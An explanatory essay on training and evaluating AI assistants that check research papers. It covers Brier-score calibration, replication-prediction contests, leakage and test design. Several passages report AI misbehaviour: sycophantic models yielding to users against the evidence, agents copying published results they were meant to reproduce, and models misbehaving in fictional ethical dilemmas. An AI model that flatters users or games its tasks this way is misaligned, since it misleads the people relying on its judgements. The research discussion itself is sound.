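| Papers with replication outcomes | Whether the effect appeared again in new data | A failed replication means that someone made a mistake |

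An assistant trained only on flawed papers can get a perfect Brier score by always stating a 100% chance that the paper is flawed, without reading it, so it learns to find fault. Training only on sound papers teaches it to defer, because it can get the same score by always answering 0%. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but it only rewards the assistant for stating the right confidence about its training papers, which may be very different from the papers users bring.

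An even mix of wrong and correct papers has a milder form of the same problem. With the hit rate and false-alarm rate used earlier (80% and 20%), a training paper that the assistant contradicts has an 80% chance of being wrong. If 10% of users' papers are wrong, the chance for a user's paper that it contradicts is only 31%. A developer can make the training mix resemble real use, or state the base rate with each example and vary it so that the assistant learns to account for it.

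The training data should also have separate labels for whether the code gives the reported number, whether the paper has an error that changes its conclusion, and whether the effect would appear in a new sample, because the answers can differ for one paper. If the data merged these labels into a single "bad paper" label, an assistant would learn to suspect the economists' code because findings like theirs often fail to replicate.

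Planted errors are the easiest to produce in large numbers, so they need the most care. The developer should include each paper both with and without the error, so that the assistant can't use the topic or the authors' names to guess which papers are flawed. The sound copies should contain harmless edits, or the assistant may learn to spot edited text instead of errors. For some errors, the developer should change the data or code and then recalculate every table. An error like the miscounted supervisors would then leave the paper consistent, as many real errors do.

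Verified papers and confirmed corrections would provide some of what planted errors lack. To use a correction, the developer needs the paper as it was before the correction, along with papers from the same journal and year that were never corrected. Some of those will contain errors that nobody has found. If the assistant finds such an error and puts the chance of an error at 97%, but the paper is labelled "sound", it will receive a penalty of 0.94, and training will discourage the behaviour the developer wants. A specialist should therefore review cases where the assistant confidently disagrees with a label before they are scored, as the physicists did when GPT-6 Astra disputed their answers.

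Real outcomes are scarce, and the developer has to keep some out of training to test the assistant. SCORE's replications covered 164 papers, whereas Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions. Splitting papers into smaller tasks helps a little, though three tasks from one paper provide less information than three papers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes 310 tasks from 100 machine learning and AI-for-science papers, in which an agent has to reproduce a figure without seeing the original plot. Hiding the published result is a good idea here too, since agents that see it sometimes copy it.

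Running the assistant many times on each paper provides more training signal from the same labels. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) builds confidence targets partly from a model's success rate over repeated attempts. If the assistant correctly identifies the cause of a gap in 3 attempts out of 10, it should learn to be about 30% confident, even in the attempts that succeeded.

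### Yielding too easily and contradicting too readily

A calibrated first answer is of limited use if the assistant abandons it as soon as someone objects. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. An assistant that reanalyses a paper can give in to the user, who may want the paper to be wrong, or defer to the paper's conclusions.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that both come from giving too much weight to claims in the prompt. The researchers gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions along with a claim that one of the wrong answers was right. The models followed the claim more often when it seemed to come from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. They followed the user's claim about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when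 the user would see it, so pleasing the user can't be the whole explanation.

A model trained to stand firm may also ignore good evidence. Shapira and colleagues compared two Claude models on a set of suggestions, half of which were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a credible source. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would look far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it hardly distinguished between a user's opinion and a credible source.

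Training against sycophancy can cause this stubbornness. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting the user accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted 65% to 80%.

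In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model dropped a right answer when the user merely objected, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given a relevant reference note. In one fact-checking test, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure lowered the first rate by 33 percentage points, but also lowered the second by 49 to 54 points. The same training improved both rates on a set of questions about obscure people and things, so the damage isn't inevitable. Training for both goals at once helped, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two rates still did not improve together.

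All four of their models were small, and the trade-off may depend partly on how much room a model has to reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model can't finish its reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction. With enough room, sycophancy and self-correction become separable, and pushback leads to more self-correction than sycophancy. An assistant should therefore recheck the disputed step at length before it replies to an objection.

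An assistant that contradicts users by reflex also makes plain mistakes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who correctly believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and a model that answers 5. A test that counts only how often a model agrees with false claims would miss that failure. Similarly, an assistant checking a paper might object to a sound standard error because its training rewarded objections.

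The Brier score can discourage both habits if the developer uses it to score the probability the assistant states at the end of a conversation. Suppose the assistant starts at 31% and the user replies that the economists are famous, or that the programme is obviously a waste of money. Neither remark is evidence about the code, so moving to 5% or 90% will usually earn the assistant a larger penalty than staying at 31%. If the user instead points out the line that miscounts the supervisors, the assistant will get a larger penalty for staying at 31% than for updating its estimate.

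This training works only if users' objections are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If every user who objects is mistaken, the assistant will learn to treat objections as evidence for its own view. Likewise, flawed papers in the training data should have prestigious authors as often as flawed papers in the real literature do.

### Whether the training carries over

Users will bring papers whose fields or errors are missing from the training set. In the calibration experiments, training on one kind of question roughly halved the calibration error on others, which gives some hope that calibration will carry over to these papers. But an error of around 0.2 remained, so good calibration on familiar papers is weak evidence of good calibration elsewhere.

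Skill at judging research also seems to transfer to some extent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to predict which of two research ideas would work better. The best model was right 67% of the time on a separate dataset that other researchers built by a different method, clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. This result measures accuracy, not whether the models were more confident when they were right. Both datasets also test choices between ideas, a very different task from finding a mistake in an economist's code.

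Evidence from safety training is more mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped.

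These experiments concerned conduct, not probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about paper checking. They do suggest that training on thousands of near-identical planted errors could produce an assistant that is excellent at finding planted errors but not good at much else. A developer could add varied examples that explain the reasoning, such as why a failed replication is weak evidence of a coding error, or how adjusting for earlier earnings can shrink a standard error. To test whether that helps, the developer could leave one type of error or one field out of training and check the assistant's confidence on what was left out.

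## Testing that confidence on replications it has not seen

An assistant can score well on practice papers by learning their quirks, so a developer also needs to check its probabilities against replications whose results the assistant couldn't have known. The assistant reads a paper and states a probability that its main claim will replicate, such as 60% for the claim that job training raises earnings. Another team then tests the claim on new workers, or reveals the results of a study it has finished but not published, and the developer compares the 60% with what the team found. The developer has to keep this result, called a held-out outcome, out of the assistant's training.

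A 60% forecast fits either result, so one claim tells the developer almost nothing and the test needs many.

### The parts of a Brier score

Suppose an assistant rates ten claims, five at 90% and five at 30%.

| Stated probability | Claims | Replicated | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 30% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

On the Brier score, the four successes rated 90% cost 0.01 each and the one failure costs 0.81. The four failures rated 30% cost 0.09 each and the one success costs 0.49. The total is 1.70, an average of 0.17 per claim. The same number comes from a formula with three parts:

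Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that replicate, r. It equals r(1 − r), which is 0.25 here and would be 0.09 if nine of the ten had replicated. A forecaster who gave the overall replication rate as the probability for every claim would get a score equal to the uncertainty.

Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's observed rate and the overall rate. The groups' rates of 80% and 20% are both 30 points from the overall 50%, so resolution is 0.09. Calibration error is the average squared distance between the stated and observed rates. Both groups are 10 points off, so it is 0.01. (The calibration errors in the training experiments above were unsquared gaps.) The formula gives 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.17 again.

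If the assistant had stated 80% and 20% instead, its score would have improved to 0.16 with no more information about the papers. To improve its resolution, it would have to get better at telling which claims will replicate.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The largest public test of this kind is a contest described in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams could use any automated method, including language models. For each claim, they received details of the article, the wording of the result and, where available, its effect size and p-value. They trained their systems on hundreds of earlier replication outcomes. The first round was scored against outcomes from SCORE that were still unpublished.

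| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams whose best entry beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. In round 1, every team did better than random numbers, which would score about 0.33 on average, but none did better than the constant 50%. The claims the teams rated highest replicated only slightly more often than those they rated lowest.

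For round 2, the teams could also train on the outcomes from round 1. All 15 beat 0.25, and the top fifth of claims replicated 78% of the time, compared with 33% for the bottom fifth. The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66. AUC is the chance that a claim that replicated has a higher rating than one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. Always predicting replication would have been 55% accurate in round 2, so the typical system had a modest advantage.

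The round 2 forecasts were still too extreme. According to the Center for Open Science, claims rated below 30% replicated more often than forecast, and claims in the top band replicated less often than forecast.

In round 3, only 8 of the 15 teams beat 0.25. The forecasts still separated the claims fairly well: the Center for Open Science reports that the fifth of claims rated highest replicated 61% of the time and the fifth rated lowest 29%. Uncertainty hardly changed across the rounds (0.249, 0.247 and 0.249). The Center thinks calibration may have been the bigger problem, because the claims with the highest ratings replicated much less often than those ratings predicted. The teams had seen replication rates of 52% and 55% in earlier rounds and may have expected something similar, but only 46% of the new claims replicated.

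A rough calculation supports that explanation. Splitting each round's claims into the top fifth, the bottom fifth and the rest gives a resolution of about 0.02 in round 2 and 0.01 in round 3. A typical system with perfect calibration would therefore have scored about 0.24 in round 3, only 0.01 better than the constant 50%. Stating every probability 10 points too high worsens the score by exactly 0.01 (0.1²), enough to cancel that advantage. Even a forecaster who had stated the average rate from the first two rounds for every claim would have scored 0.254.

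The lower rate may have been due to chance. With 41 claims, the margin of error on an observed rate is about 15 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.25/41)), so claims with a true replication rate of 55% could easily produce an observed rate of 46%. The claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour.

The Center's comparison uses each team's best entry, chosen after the outcomes were known, and in round 1 a team could submit up to three. Suppose a team with no skill submits three sets of ratings, tossing a coin to rate each claim 40% or 60%. The chance that at least one set beats 0.25 is about 60% with 41 claims, but only about a third with 130. If teams could still submit three sets in round 3, eight successes out of 15 are weak evidence of skill. Luck alone would be very unlikely to produce the 15 out of 15 in round 2.

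The Center promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated forecasts, but does not seem to have published it by early December. It wants models to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone treats automated prediction as a workable way to evaluate research. To score that low, a well-calibrated system would have to sort claims into two equal groups, one in which about 72% replicate and one in which about 28% do. The teams did not come close in round 3.

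### People, markets and earlier machines

SCORE also collected forecasts from people. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared two forecasting methods on 3,000 papers. One was a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a claim replicates, so the price can serve as a probability. In the other, repliCATS, groups discussed each claim and the organisers combined their estimates.

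Only 37 replications were available to check the forecasts. The markets and repliCATS both had a median AUC of 0.76. With 50% as the cutoff, the markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and repliCATS 68%, a difference of about two claims. The Center for Open Science quotes success rates of 76% and 78%, but those use the best-performing measure for each method.

Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that SCORE's three automated systems did worse, failing to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The systems were designed to predict experts' assessments, so at best they could learn what experts believed. At Metascience 2019, researchers had presented a model with an AUC of up to 0.78 and said it was as accurate as prediction markets. SCORE's results are a reason to be cautious about that earlier result.

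The median AUC of 0.66 in round 2 of the challenge was therefore higher than that of SCORE's machines. People achieved 0.76, but on different claims. According to the preprint, the top systems matched or beat earlier efforts on some comparisons.

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) shows that a simple rule can be hard to beat. Researchers collected forecasts on 100 claims about the pandemic from beginners, who were undergraduates, and from experienced forecasters, who were mainly doctoral students and early-career researchers. They ran 29 replications large enough to use, and 19 succeeded.

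| Forecast | Share of the 29 claims on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|
| "It will replicate" every time | 66% |
| Experienced forecasters, average | 61% |
| Beginners, average | 69% |
| Final market price | 69% |
| Average survey answer | 72% |
| Market's opening price, set from the original p-value | 76% |

Each claim accounts for about 3.4 percentage points, so these differences amount to a few claims. Still, there is no sign that experience helped or that trading did better than a formula that used only the p-value. No AI system took part, but an assistant tested on these claims should be required to beat both the formula and a coin toss.

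The study's other accuracy measure was one minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. The experienced group averaged 0.57 and the beginners 0.58, but someone who said 100% every time would have scored 0.66. This measure is an improper score, so it rewards the wrong behaviour, as improper scores also do in training.

People also tend to be too optimistic about replication. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran markets on whether well-known experiments in psychology and decision making would replicate. The markets predicted that 70% would, but 57% did. Markets in earlier studies had overestimated the rate by 14 percentage points on average. An assistant that learned from researchers' opinions how often studies replicate could pick up the same bias.

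The best constant answer depends on the claims. For the COVID-19 claims it was "yes", but Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability*, a reanalysis of markets on an earlier set of psychology studies, found that the markets did not do significantly better than always betting on failure. A fair test should therefore choose the constant answer in advance, using the replication rate from earlier studies. Otherwise the comparison forecaster will have information the assistant didn't have.

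### Outcomes the model may already know

A model that has read a replication's results can recall them instead of judging the paper, a problem called leakage. SCORE's results have been public since April 2026, so its claims are no longer a clean test for models whose training data extends past that date.

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used 14 experiments whose replication results had been public since 2018. They had language models answer the experiments' questions in the role of participants, 1,000 times per setting, and ran the usual statistical tests on the answers. The models, which included GPT-4o, came out years after the replication results and may have learned some of them in training, although the researchers never asked the models to predict a replication directly.

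Their results are even harder to interpret because there were so few studies. The headline score came from one model, which got an F1 (a combination of precision and hit rate) of 77% on 11 usable studies. Answering "it replicates" for all 11 would have scored 78%.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a better-documented set of 39 SCORE papers, of which 20 met the criteria for successful replication and 19 did not. Because the split is nearly even, an assistant that gave the same answer for every paper would do little better than chance. But their data are also public, so the set is now more useful for practice than for a final test. An assistant with web access could also look up results published after its training ended, so the tester should block searches or check the search log.

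The safest approach is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the results. In the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, planned to open in December 2026, entrants will forecast the results of randomised trials from researchers' plans. The organisers will drop any trial whose results are shared before the March 2027 deadline, and entrants who might know results early must disclose that. These trials are new studies, but the same rules would work for replications.

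The drawback is that the organisers don't expect trial results until between March and December 2027, by which time developers may have replaced the models that made the forecasts. Using finished but unpublished replications, as the Center did, gives a quicker answer, provided nobody leaks them. A developer could use unpublished results to decide whether to release a model, and future results to check that the score was genuine.

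Leakage can also happen within a dataset. SCORE tested several claims from some papers. If one claim from a paper is in the training set and another is in the test set, the assistant may recognise the paper and reuse the first claim's outcome. All claims from one paper should therefore go in the same set.

### Enough claims from the right fields

To check calibration, the tester compares stated and observed rates within bands, such as all claims rated between 60% and 70%. Estimating an observed rate near one half to within 10 percentage points requires about 96 claims (0.25 × (1.96/0.10)²). Ten such bands would need about 960 claims, more than three times the 303 in all three rounds of the challenge. With 41 claims, ten equal bands would average about four claims each. Pooling the forecasts of 15 teams makes the bars on a chart look steadier but adds no claims, because all the teams rated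 the same 41.

Comparing overall scores takes fewer claims. Suppose a well-calibrated assistant rates half of the claims 70% and half 30%, for an expected score of 0.21. A test would need about 165 claims to have an 80% chance of showing that this score is significantly better than 0.25. With 41 claims, the chance is about 30%, so the test would usually fail to detect the assistant's advantage.

Splitting a small test by field makes its results even less reliable. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) studied how people and AI can forecast replications together. A review on PREreview objects that five claims per field are too few to distinguish the study's rankings of methods within fields from noise. It recommends pooling all 30 claims and choosing the main measure in advance. That would be better, though 30 claims could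 still reveal only a large difference between methods.

A test should still include fields missing from the training data. If a new field differs only in its overall replication rate, the forecasts are easy to correct. For example, the rate fell from 55% to 46% between rounds 2 and 3, which multiplies the odds by about 0.7, so a forecast of 60% should become about 51%. This kind of adjustment won't help if the assistant can't tell which claims in the new field are likely to replicate. Testers should therefore report resolution and calibration separately for each field with enough claims.

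### Replication outcomes and analysis errors

Even a large test on replications can't show whether an assistant is good at finding errors in papers, because sound studies can fail to replicate and flawed ones can replicate.

Suppose 10% of papers have an error that changes their conclusion, and that 30% of those replicate, compared with 52% of the rest. These invented rates give an overall replication rate of about 50%. After a failed replication, the chance that a paper has such an error rises from 10% to only about 14%. After a successful one, it falls to about 6%. Neither result justifies accusing the economists of a mistake, or clearing them of one, without looking at the analysis.

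A new study of other workers might find that training raises earnings even if the economists' code miscounts 100 supervisors. If the developer used that replication to score forecasts of whether the paper contained an error, an assistant that was 97% sure of the mistake would be penalised even though it was right, while one that missed it and trusted the paper would get an excellent score.

Replication outcomes are also noisy measures of whether an effect exists. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) examined the methods SCORE used to judge success and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite conclusion. This limits how accurate any forecast can be. If half of the claims were true and replicated 90% of the time, and the rest were false and replicated 2.5% of the time, a forecaster who knew which were true would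 still have an average Brier score of about 0.06.

### A fuller test

A better test would ask the assistant two questions about each paper and score the answers separately. The assistant would receive the paper, the data and, where available, the code, and would state:

- the probability that the analysis has an error that changes the paper's conclusion
- the probability that a particular planned replication will find a significant effect in the same direction

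The second question has to include the replication plan, because the answer depends on the replication's sample size. If training raises earnings by $12 a week, a new study of 2,000 workers has about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant gain, while a study of 10,000 has about a 92% chance. The assistant could reasonably give the flawed training paper a 97% chance of containing an error and a 60% chance of replicating.

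New replications would show whether the assistant correctly forecasts which findings will replicate. Corrections that authors confirm are the strongest evidence that the errors it finds are real, but they are not enough on their own. If the tester contacted authors only about papers the assistant had flagged, any flawed papers it missed would be counted as sound. People who don't know the assistant's forecasts should therefore also check a random sample of the papers it didn't flag. Authors may deny real errors, so independent specialists should settle disputes, and the tester should report how many errors the authors accepted.

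The Institute for Replication already runs checks that could supply such outcomes. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) describe 67 teams that followed a standard protocol to check 64 recent articles and record any coding errors. The teams judged 58% of the articles fully reproducible from the final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. A test that supplied only final datasets would therefore miss many problems that arise earlier. Those results are now public, but the institute could withhold its findings on a future set of articles until the assistants had given their forecasts.

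The comparison forecaster would state only the base rates from earlier studies, perhaps 10% for an error and 50% for replication. The two questions need different benchmarks. Someone who gives every paper a 10% chance of an error scores 0.09 if that rate is right, so an assistant could easily beat 0.25 on that question and still do worse than the base rate.

The earlier example of 1,000 papers shows what a good score would look like. Its rows apply to an assistant that knows its own error rates and states well-calibrated probabilities.

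| Forecaster | Brier score for errors | Papers needed to show it beats the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| States 10% for every paper | 0.090 | |
| Gives 31% to papers its reanalysis contradicts and 3% to the rest | 0.075 | about 350 |
| Gives 97% when it has traced the gap to a plain mistake and 4% otherwise | 0.036 | about 110 |

The last column gives roughly how many papers a test would need for an 80% chance of a significant result. Tracing the cause of a gap makes the assistant more useful and its skill easier to demonstrate. Even 110 papers would be a large project, since the institute took two years to check 64, but several developers could share the cost and test their models on the same papers.

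The tester should also compare the assistant with a forecaster that uses only the original p-value, because a similar rule did as well as any method on the COVID-19 claims. It would also help to run the assistant twice, once with only the paper and once with the data as well. If the data don't improve its replication forecasts, the reanalysis hasn't helped with prediction, though it may still have found errors. Each developer should register a single set of forecasts in advance, so that nobody can make several and choose the best afterwards.
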